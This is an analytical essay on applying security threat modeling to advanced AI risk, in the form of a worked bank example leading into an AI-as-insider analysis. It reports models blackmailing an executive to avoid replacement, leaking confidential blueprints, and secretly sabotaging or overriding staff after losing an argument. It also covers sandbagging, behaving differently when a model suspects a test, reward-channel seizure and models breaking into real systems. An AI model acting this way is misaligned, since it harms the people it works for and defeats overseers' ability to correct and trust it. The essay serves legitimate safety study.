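# How well security threat modeling transfers to advanced AI risk

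## What a security threat model is, and how AI researchers adopted it

Threat modeling is a method in computer security for working out who might attack a system, what they could damage and where they could get in, ideally while the design is still easy to change. The result, a threat model, is a statement of what the designers protect, against whom, under what conditions, and what they leave unprotected. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work on the method from about 1999. Researchers concerned with advanced AI have since borrowed it, along with its vocabulary of adversaries, attack surfaces and insiders, to think about systems that might help people do great harm or might cause it themselves. Borrowing the method is useful only if the reasoning behind these terms still works for a capable AI, and that reasoning rests on assumptions that security engineers rarely have to spell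 out.

### The parts of a threat model

Security differs from ordinary reliability because it involves adversaries, which are agents that search for flaws in a defence and adapt to it. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues give the standard explanation of this difference in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article in Microsoft's magazine for developers. A designer might dismiss a flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of showing up at random, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

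An asset is anything of value that the threat model is meant to protect, such as money, medical records, or the availability of a service. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. Hernan and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective element of the method, since people trust one another only for particular purposes. You might trust your dentist to treat your teeth, for example, but probably not to repair your car. The attack surface is all the points at which an adversary could act on the system. For a bank, these include the login page and the help desk that resets passwords.

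Engineers also have to decide how much the adversary knows, and they usually assume it is nearly everything. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble even if the enemy stole it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) retell this history in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* for an AI industry that mostly prefers to hide how its systems work. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but they object to relying on it because secrecy creates false confidence and shuts out the people who would have found the flaws.

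Hall and colleagues also briefly describe what goes into a threat model. Designers state which guarantees the system offers, against which kinds of threat and under what conditions, and which functions and threats the guarantees exclude. Hall and colleagues call these exclusions "negative guarantees" and consider them as important as the positive ones.

People write down threat models they know to be incomplete mainly because nobody can produce a complete one. Hernan and colleagues admit that engineers cannot yet prove that a system resists a given attack, even if every component does, and threats often appear only when someone joins two systems together. Hall and colleagues add that nobody can write a single specification of "secure" that suits every use. When a model's limits are stated, users can see where not to rely on a tool, and developers can plan for the failures they have not prevented.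 If an assumption proves false, other researchers can quickly see what else depended on it. For example, the cryptographers who broke a scheme called SIDH noted in their paper's abstract that the attack extended to SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

Hall and colleagues hold that anyone who thinks of a new threat should be able to read a short passage of the specification and tell whether the designers meant to cover it. This requires a boundary around everything the designers left out, rather than a list of the exclusions they remembered. Hall and colleagues think AI research has made progress on positive guarantees but engaged less with negative ones.

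### An online bank, worked through

Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the 2006 article, organises threat modeling around four questions. He explains why he chose their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). Suppose a bank wants to let customers send money from a phone app.

To answer *What are we working on?*, the team sketches a customer with a phone, a server program that receives transfer orders, and a database of balances. An arrow from the phone to the server crosses a trust boundary, while another from the server to the database stays inside it. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" tempts a team to revisit everything it has ever made. On the advice of Hernan and colleagues, the team treats the phone as an outside party whose behaviour it cannot control, because an attacker doesn't have to use the bank's app and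 can send the server anything.

To answer *What can go wrong?*, the team can use STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, and the properties come from Hernan and colleagues.

| Threat | Meaning | Property at stake | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making a false claim of identity | Authentication | A thief logs in with a stolen password |
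| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | Someone alters the payee's account number in transit |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation | A customer sends money and insists she never did |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality | A stranger reads customers' balances |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | A flood of bogus requests stops payments on payday |
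| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | A customer's login acquires a clerk's powers |

Which threats apply depends on the part of the sketch. Hernan and colleagues assign all six to running programs; tampering, disclosure and denial of service to stored data and data in motion; and spoofing and repudiation to outside parties. The bank's diagram therefore has seventeen combinations to check (six for the server program, three for the database, three for each of the two arrows, and two for the customer). The team relies less on memory because it works through the diagram.

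*What are we going to do about it?* Shostack lists four options: mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The bank might mitigate password theft by asking for a second proof of identity, and transfer some of the remaining risk by insuring against fraud. It might eliminate a risk by dropping a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company must then guard even though nobody will use them again.

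To answer *Did we do a good job?*, the team checks that the diagram matches the system and that someone has fixed the problems the team found. Over the following years, it can also track whether outside testers find fewer or milder flaws. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* words the question as whether the job was "good enough". Shostack sees the appeal of this wording for beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

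The team decides not to defend against one remaining threat, malicious software that controls a customer's phone. Such software can read the screen and press the buttons, so the server receives orders that look just like the customer's own. A daily limit on transfers would cap the loss, but nothing on the server can guarantee that the customer meant to pay. The finished threat model might therefore read: "Only the account holder can move money or see a balance. This holds against criminals on the internet who know the whole design and can buy stolen passwords, provided the customer's phone is not compromised. The bank does not guarantee the safety of payments from a phone that an attacker controls."

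### From the security mindset to alignment

The security writer Bruce Schneier gave the best-known description of the habit behind this exercise in *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008). He recalls opening a toy ant farm and finding a card to send to the company, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means thinking about how to make them fail.

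Readers of Schneier's blog immediately objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One commenter, Pat Cahalan, suggested instead that engineers mostly study failures that no intelligent entity causes, such as those from wind load, flooded soil or lightning, while security people study how an intelligent entity deliberately games a system. His distinction is more useful for AI because it leaves open which of the two kinds of failure an AI's failure resembles.

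Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, adopted the term "security mindset". The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, has an entry called *Security Mindset*, last edited by abramdemski (2022), that reproduces the ant-farm story. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* also credits Schneier and argues for applying the idea to AI. One of its characters explains that keeping a system out of strange states is much harder when something is selecting for those states than when they arise only by accident. A burglar selects for such states, and a powerful optimising process might do so even without hostile intent, although researchers dispute whether that amounts to having an adversary.

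The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the boldest version of the claim in a post called "Security and Alignment". The LessWrong essay *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes him as saying that "if something is an alignment problem then it's a security problem", and he held that the reverse is also true. His first reason was that an AI system that has to work in the real world needs code, hardware and rewards that stay stable despite adversaries. His second was that any serious failure that might arise naturally in a very advanced AI will probably first appear because an adversary engineered it.

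The first reason makes a security hole an alignment problem almost by definition, because a system will stop doing what its developers want if an outsider can rewrite its rewards. The second reason is a forecast about timing. It is plausible for failures that people can already provoke, such as coaxing harmful outputs from a model or extracting information from it, but less so for failures that appear only once a system is more capable than anyone attacking it. Neither reason shows that solving one problem would solve the other. The essay reports that Ian Goodfellow, a machine learning researcher, expected that it would, but it gives his view secondhand and without an argument.

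### Two senses of "threat model"

The meaning of "threat model" changed as AI researchers adopted the term. In alignment writing, it often refers to a risk scenario, a story of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Both the security meaning and this newer one appear in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its plans for AI that matches highly skilled adults across most non-physical work. One passage describes threat modeling as characterising hostile actors and their motives, and credits cybersecurity for the practice. The next describes testers having an AI system attempt the activities it would need to "carry out your threat model", which uses the term for the harmful scenario itself rather than a specification of the threat.

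Security practitioners use the word "threat" loosely, which probably made it easier for AI researchers to go from listing threats to calling each one a threat model. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some security communities use the word for the attacker instead.

A risk scenario describes only what can go wrong, without giving a guarantee, its conditions or its exclusions. A developer who blocks every step of one scenario has shown nothing about the others, whereas the bank's customers can read what the bank promises and what the promise excludes.

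### Misuse, where the method fits best

The older sense of "threat model" is almost unchanged in work on misuse, meaning harm that a person causes using an AI system. Shah and colleagues summarise the driver of this risk as the user being an adversary, an idea familiar to any security engineer.

Their analysis starts with who might want to cause severe harm and why, then turns to what the AI model would add to such a person's abilities. This produces realistic descriptions of the most likely routes to harm and the expected damage, from which the developer derives capability thresholds. A threshold marks the point where a model could make someone markedly more dangerous than they would be with the tools already available. The developer can argue that a model below the threshold can't help enough to matter, but a model above it needs safeguards. These include training the model to refuse harmful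 requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to vetted users, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since a thief could remove the refusals with a little further training.

Applying a threshold takes a lot of work. For example, one threshold is helping an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the harm he can do. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count. Running the full experiment would be unethical, so evaluators use stand-ins, such as multiple-choice questions about synthesising a pathogen. They also have to draw out as much ability from the model as a determined attacker would. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with techniques such as software tools and better prompting. Because real attackers may put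 in far more effort than the developer's own testers, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, which applies Kerckhoffs's rule to AI.

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues judged that frontier models did not yet contribute meaningfully to a bad actor's ability to cause severe harm. That judgment applied to the models of early 2025, and they expect developers to reassess the thresholds regularly as models and society's defences change.

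A bank's money is inside its trust boundary, whereas an AI developer guards a dangerous capability, and the people a bioweapon would kill are outside the developer's boundary. The central inference is the same in both cases: an attack fails if the attacker lacks the means it requires. The bank reasons this way about a thief who gets five guesses at a password, and Google DeepMind about an amateur who needs more help than the model can give.

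### Four assumptions to test

Shah and colleagues draw on computer security for misalignment too, where an AI system itself departs from what its developers intend. They treat the AI as an untrusted insider. It is easy to apply security terms such as "adversary" and "asset" to this setting, but that isn't enough for a security assumption to transfer. The conclusion that engineers draw from the assumption must also remain valid.

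Security engineers assume an adversary of bounded ability. They grade each defence by whom it stops, and *useful does not mean secure* quotes a paraphrase of Schneier that starts the scale at a little brother who wants to read your files. An engineer can then conclude that a defence will hold if breaking it would take more resources than the adversary has. With advanced AI, that conclusion stands only if someone can justify a limit on the system's abilities without assuming that the defence works.

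Security threat models also assume that the adversary is separate from what they protect. A bank can use its own servers, records and staff against a thief because they are separate from the thief. An AI developer can make the same assumption only if it keeps some way to monitor and stop the AI system that doesn't depend on the system behaving well.

When a system's attack surface can be listed, a team can argue that the system is secure by showing how much of the list it has covered. The bank's team checked seventeen combinations, dealt with what it found and recorded what it excluded, so it has some idea where the remaining risk lies. The same argument works for AI only if someone can tell when the list is long enough.

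Finally, because its assets are identifiable, the bank can count its money to find out whether it has failed to protect it. If the assets are intact, the bank infers that no serious harm has occurred. The same inference works for AI if the harm damages something that somebody could have identified and guarded beforehand.

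## Whether there is an adversary, and whether its abilities can be bounded

A bank's engineers know that thieves exist. An AI developer knows that some of its users are hostile, but it is much less clear whether the developer faces an adversary when training a model to behave well. This matters because a model that fails 1% of the time by chance can fail far more often when someone is looking for inputs that make it fail.

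### Finding flaws without hostility

The argument for treating alignment as a security problem does not require the AI to be hostile. Researchers around Eliezer Yudkowsky described an "AI safety mindset" modelled on the security mindset, and they accept that the AI will not be an adversary if everything goes right. But they claim that a system pursuing an objective hard enough will find the same strange cases that an attacker would look for.

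One example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control the reward and so train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the reward channel. This would not be a malfunction, because Hutter defined AIXI only to maximise that number. Similarly, Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would take up science and art. But it would score far higher by building a device that sends it encrypted streams of zeros and then reveals the key.

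*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that models which find hundreds of software vulnerabilities will be just as effective at finding tax loopholes. An AI told to reduce a client's tax bill isn't trying to harm the treasury, but the treasury loses as much money as it would if the AI were.

Yudkowsky's circle also put the difference between engineering and security in logical terms. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a security engineer needs to find one that withstands every attack within the opponent's reach. The security requirement is harder to meet, and it is also harder to tell when it has been met, because a thousand failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail. On this view, a powerful optimiser imposes the same requirement on AI design whether or not it is hostile.

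Scott Garrabrant explains in *Optimization Amplifies* that optimising makes very rare outcomes likely, because it searches through many options and keeps an extreme one. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a gap in the objective and outscores every plan that doesn't. Picking one plan at random gives a one-in-a-million chance of getting such a plan. If we instead draw ten million plans at random and keep the highest scorer, the probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%.

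Garrabrant adds that strong optimisation magnifies small errors in the target. If you draw a handful of random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from a point just below 0.5, it could be near either end. If you draw a great many, it will almost certainly be near 1, but moving the point to just above 0.5 makes it almost certainly near 0. He says all this applies to any optimisation, not only the adversarial kind.

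According to a comment under *useful does not mean secure*, Garrabrant thought the core idea of Yudkowsky's dialogue on the security mindset might be that the root problem is optimisation that finds loopholes, and that developers are likely to get an adversary if they handle that problem badly. Security thinking would then be mainly a way to avoid creating an adversary, and only secondarily a way to fight one.

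Another commenter there doubts that real systems will optimise in this way, because extreme states of the world are good for only a few goals, and a system that is unsure of its goal, or has learned people's caution, will tend to avoid them. This is a fair objection to reasoning from AIXI, which has one explicit goal and no common sense, but systems that developers train to score well can still find loopholes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, detected many cases of cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

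### The 99% argument

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope made the most direct attack on the analogy, arguing first that machine learning doesn't behave like computer security, so intuitions from one are a poor guide to the other. Security protocols are brittle. For example, websites add random data, called a salt, to a password before scrambling it for storage, and the salt would be nearly useless if added afterwards. Neural networks are much more tolerant of changes, and often still work after researchers swap neighbouring layers or double a model's size.

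His central premise is that nothing in training searches for flaws in the developer's method. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors, does not change its tendencies in response to a good alignment technique. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it, but an alignment technique that works 99% of the time will keep working at that rate.

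The gap is large even if attackers don't learn from their failures. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past a filter, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Attackers who do learn need fewer attempts. If a developer uses a technique with a 99% success rate in a single training run, the chance of failure is 1%, and nobody keeps retrying until it fails. But the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of runs, reaching about 63% over 100 independent runs.

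Pope agrees that chatbots face adversaries, but says these are the users. ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. He also denies that an AI with good values has to withstand every possible attack on them. Enough pain or starvation could make any person act badly, and people try to avoid such situations. He thinks AI systems that try to avoid corrupting inputs would be much easier to build than systems that no input can corrupt.

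He concedes that a bad enough alignment failure would make the misaligned AI an adversary. But he insists that this possibility does not make today's research adversarial, and that developers should aim to avoid creating hostile systems.

One critic replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". An alignment technique might work only because the AI isn't thinking about it, and nobody knows whether it would still work once the AI is. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, although he agreed that a misaligned AI would. The critic accepted that training is neutral, but described it as a search through possible programs in which most objectives miss the narrow target of an aligned system. The two now agreed about when an adversary exists but still disagreed about how often ordinary training would produce one,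 and the security analogy gives no way to estimate that.

A commenter under *useful does not mean secure* takes a position between them. If developers build a detector to catch misalignment early, no strong adversary is working against it yet. But if the detector misses a case by chance, an adversary can emerge, and the mistake is then hard to correct. Developers therefore need very low failure rates, but they don't need to defeat an attacker. This seems the most accurate version of the analogy for training. It is consistent with Pope's arithmetic but not with his conclusion that 99% is nearly good enough, because a 1% chance of irreversible failure is far higher than engineers accept for a bridge.

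The arithmetic also works only if the "99%" applies to the situations the AI will eventually face. Pope has some evidence that training carries over to new situations. In one study he cites, pretraining on text shifted the language model RoBERTa from exploiting shortcuts in a small set of examples to drawing the appropriate linguistic generalisation. But a result about language is weak evidence of how an AI will behave once it can do serious damage.

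A technique can work 99% of the time in testing and much less often elsewhere simply because the circumstances have changed. Pope is right that gradient descent isn't an adversary, but a developer still can't assume the 99% success rate will hold in new circumstances without evidence that the training generalises.

### How to state an adversary's limits

Whether the adversary is a user or a misaligned AI, a security engineer would next ask what it can do. Cryptographers answer this most precisely, by stating the adversary's limits as an amount of computing work, so the engineer does not need to know who the adversary is or what it wants. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker with a million machines, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

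This calculation holds only if the attacker has no better method than trying every key, which cryptographers usually can't prove. For example, the security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and nobody has proved that this is hard for ordinary computers. Schneier has long warned that anyone can invent a cipher that he himself can't break. Confidence in a cipher therefore comes from years of the best experts looking for a shortcut and failing to find one.

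Years of failed attacks on a design show only that human experts could not break it with the tools they had. If AI models can find hundreds of vulnerabilities in complex software, as Schneier on Security reports, an expert using one may be able to break that design.

The researcher Beren Millidge wants alignment researchers to state their adversary's limits too. He complains that they are often vague about this, and tacitly assume either a scaled-up version of current AI or something close to omniscient. He suggests a rough hierarchy, which he calls a first stab:

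| Level | What the AI can do | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scaled-up current methods | Knows most of what is on the internet and can do some planning | Needs a lot of data, learns mainly by trial and error, and copes poorly with unfamiliar situations |
| 2. Deep learning with major advances | Reads about an algorithm, writes code for it and runs it; estimates probabilities well | Cannot handle problems with intractably many possibilities |
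| 3. Superintelligence | Matches the scientific output of a whole civilisation and predicts people very accurately | Obeys known limits on computation and needs some new data to invent new technology |
| 4. Unbounded AIXI | Searches all possible programs for one that defeats the defence | Nothing |

Millidge argues against always preparing for the fourth level. Security takes resources, and most people sensibly don't protect their email against the NSA. If researchers reject every method that would fail against an unbounded AI, they may discard one that would work against the AI they actually face.

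This is good security practice, but it requires developers to know which level they are facing, and that can change as models gain new abilities. Models in late 2026 routinely write and run code, an ability that Millidge reserved for level 2. At higher levels, the remaining limits also become less useful to a defender. A level 3 system can't quickly solve the hardest computational problems, but it doesn't have to if it can persuade an employee to give it a password.

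### When the adversary is fully specified

Stating the adversary's limits does not ensure that anyone can build a defence. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini made this point to alignment researchers in a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. For example, a classifier correctly identifies a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after changes that a person can barely see, it labels the cat as guacamole with 99% confidence.

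Researchers studying attacks on image classifiers had a well-defined threat model. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model who could alter any pixel, and the defender's goal was to keep the correct label. They also had a standard way to find flaws. Gradient descent, which training uses to adjust the model and reduce its errors, can also be used to adjust the image and increase them. No comparable procedure finds all the bugs in an ordinary program.

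The defences mostly failed anyway. Carlini demonstrated this on one published at a leading security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images, and when its designers ran their own attack, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. An attack should lower accuracy, so Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The best defences improved for some years, but progress then levelled off, after more than 9,000 papers on the subject.

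Respectable accuracy under attack may still offer little protection. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini puts the usual figure at 50% to 70%. Even at 70%, if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries four times will succeed at least once about 76% of the time.

Carlini expects language models to be harder to defend than image classifiers in one crucial respect. Nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 when a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, but he thinks nobody can do this for a language model.

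He also argues for testing against adversaries even when none is present, because if someone who is trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. This is reassuring as long as the tester searches better than the model does, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve. A successful attack is less informative, since an input that a determined attacker can find may never come up in ordinary use. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Pope, who rejects the security analogy, gives similar advice.

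### Whether measurement can set the bound

Developers can't calculate the limits of an AI's abilities the way they can calculate how long it would take to try every encryption key, so they have to test the AI. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish only lower bounds on ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or further training. For example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

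To assess misuse, evaluators only have to draw out as much ability as an attacker could, but a misaligned AI might use abilities that no human has managed to draw out. It might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Barnett and Thiergart accept that further training might expose hidden skills when people can supply examples of them, but nobody can supply examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

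Evaluators have made some progress in checking for sandbagging. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

The "only lower bounds" objection is a little too strict, because cryptographers don't have proofs either. If a model still fails after a long and skilful effort to make it succeed, that is some evidence of a limit. The more serious problem is that this evidence goes out of date quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Episode 47 of the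 podcast AXRP (2026) mentions a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post about METR's updated estimates, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If a developer's safety argument depends on its models being able to handle only a tenth of the work that a dangerous project would require, that margin lasts about a year at the tenfold rate.

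Cryptographers can keep ahead of growth like this by making keys slightly longer. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so ten extra bits would offset three years of doubling every 3.6 months. AI developers know of no similar setting that they can turn up slightly to make a safeguard twice as hard to defeat.

Time horizons are also an imperfect measure of ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. A model with a ten times longer horizon therefore isn't necessarily ten times better at defeating safeguards, and a small gain on a benchmark could make a model much more dangerous. METR itself has reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

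Developers already rely on such bounds. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and Barnett and Thiergart note that such arguments often start from the premise that a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. This is the right form for a security argument, because it limits the adversary without assuming that the defence works. But the premise becomes weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included a safety buffer to allow for this. Developers test for weaker "precursor" abilities, which should give them time to act before the dangerous ones appear. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that the precursors will appear first, or early enough. If a dangerous ability arrives together with its precursor, or between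 rounds of testing, the developer gets no warning.

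## When the threat comes from the system being protected

A bank that can keep thieves away from its money does not need to know exactly how clever they are. A developer can't rely on that separation with an advanced AI model, which can be both the asset being protected and the threat. The developer guards the model's weights against theft, but also gives the model access to code, email and servers that it could use to do harm.

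Suppose the bank uses an AI agent to do a clerk's job, reading customers' messages and sending payments. A thief has to steal a password or gain extra privileges, and each step gives the bank a chance to stop him, but the agent already has every privilege it needs to misdirect a payment. The bank can't solve this by locking the agent out, because the agent needs access to do its job.

Banks faced this problem long before AI, because clerks can steal. Security specialists call such a clerk an insider, meaning someone who can do harm through access that the organisation legitimately gave them. Banks limit what each employee can do, keep logs, and require a second signature on large payments. These controls also address part of the AI problem, but how large a part depends on the assumptions about people behind the term "insider".

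### Three versions of the insider

Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer make the simplest case for extending the term "insider" to AI in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting, or intending to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. They write that the definition works for AI if you replace "person" with "entity". They expect the usual protections to carry over too, including vetting before an organisation grants access and monitoring afterwards. But they admit that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, so AI developers would be borrowing methods that few people have tested properly even on humans.

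Words like "betrays" and "purposes" suggest an insider with aims of its own, although Martin and Mercer accept that AI can also cause harm unwittingly. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, say explicitly that bad intent is not necessary. Their policy memorandum, written mostly by staff of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, starts from a US government definition that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an AI model qualifies if it has authorised access and can take damaging actions. They call this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. But most existing rules apply to "a person" or to "personnel", so an agency's insider programme may not cover an AI model that reads the same secret files as its analysts.

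"Functionally indistinguishable" is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked file is equally public whether a person or a model leaked it. But the same defences may not work against both. The threat of prison might deter an analyst, while nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive avoids the question of motive (Nadella, 2026). He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and assumes only that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants the controls on a model's access to sit outside the model, following a 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

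A company can't separate the model from the asset when they are the same thing, but it can separate the model from the system that grants its permissions. This restores some of the separation that the bank had from its thief. It works only if the model can't defeat that system, so developers still have to establish a limit on the model's abilities, which they find hard to do.

Nadella's approach also makes it less important whether a model went wrong by itself or because a criminal took it over. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI, argued in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that researchers should stop separating misuse from misalignment, because as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to act autonomously. The AI's behavior will then look much like that of a misaligned AI, and only the first step will differ. Ngo notes that the technical problems are similar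 too. Looking for a model that might suddenly turn against its instructions is much the same work as looking for a hidden trigger that an attacker planted.

Ngo proposes thinking about a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that is trying to grab power illegitimately. He says that most of the time defenders won't need to know who in the group is in charge. That is true for some defences. A daily limit on what a clerk can transfer works equally well whether the clerk is greedy or being blackmailed. But who started the attack matters when the bank decides how to respond, because it can close a criminal's account, whereas a faulty model may also be serving all its other customers. Ngo himself stresses that it matters which humans are involved. Restricting open-source AI might hinder terrorists who want a bioweapon, but states would have the technology anyway, and open-source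 AI could help others defend against them.

### Motives, warning signs and vetting

Buck Shlegeris, who works on preventing AI systems from subverting their developers, considers insider threats the closest of several analogies in Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*. An organisation chooses how much access to give an employee or an AI, and more access usually means more work done and more danger. Employees go home and talk to each other, but a developer can watch everything its AI does. It can also quickly retrain the AI to follow a new procedure. However, it knows less about the AI's possible motives and strategies than an employer knows about an employee's.

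Banks have long experience with staff who steal because of debts, grudges or bribes. Even so, Martin and Mercer write that practitioners struggle to find valid warning signs in people, and that knowing what to look for in an AI is even harder.

Anthropic looked for possible motives in experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment", published in 2025. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In the main scenario, the agent was told to promote American interests. It then read that an executive with different priorities planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The agent could send emails without approval, and the researchers had left it no honest way to change his mind.

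Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Other models did so much less often, including GPT-4o at 15%. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. Either pressure alone could be enough. In a separate scenario, the company guaranteed that it would not replace the agent, but every model still leaked confidential blueprints to a competitor at least some of the time when its goals conflicted with the company's.

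This behaviour resembles a disgruntled employee's, a pattern any insider-threat analyst would recognise, but the cause may be quite different. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think that Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what its training texts had led it to expect of an AI in such a story. Misbehaviour fell when they trained a model on fiction about well-behaved AI systems, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Employers are unlikely to use a similar remedy for a disgruntled employee.

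These rates do not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results. But the artificial scenarios may have made the models look better as well as worse. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. A model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behaviour, so this is weak evidence about what the model believed. The difference is still a bad sign for vetting models before deployment, which is useful only if they behave the same way afterwards.

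In another respect, developers can vet a model far more thoroughly than employers can vet a job applicant. They can put the model through the same temptation a hundred times and then retrain it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research.

A perfect score is less reassuring if the training resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on dilemmas similar to the test's lowered its rate of misbehaviour on the test but didn't improve its results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Other training carried over better. For example, teaching a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas improved both its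 test score and its audit results, so not all of the progress comes from training on scenarios that resemble the test.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 made a covert change once, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode the staff in 13 of 20 runs and told them so, although its generation of models never blackmails in the older test. The researchers had developed this scenario by trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the numbers are a poor guide to which model is safest. The results do show that passing one test of loyalty is weak evidence that a model will pass another.

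### The break-ins of 2026

Most of this evidence comes from scenarios about invented companies, but in the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real companies.

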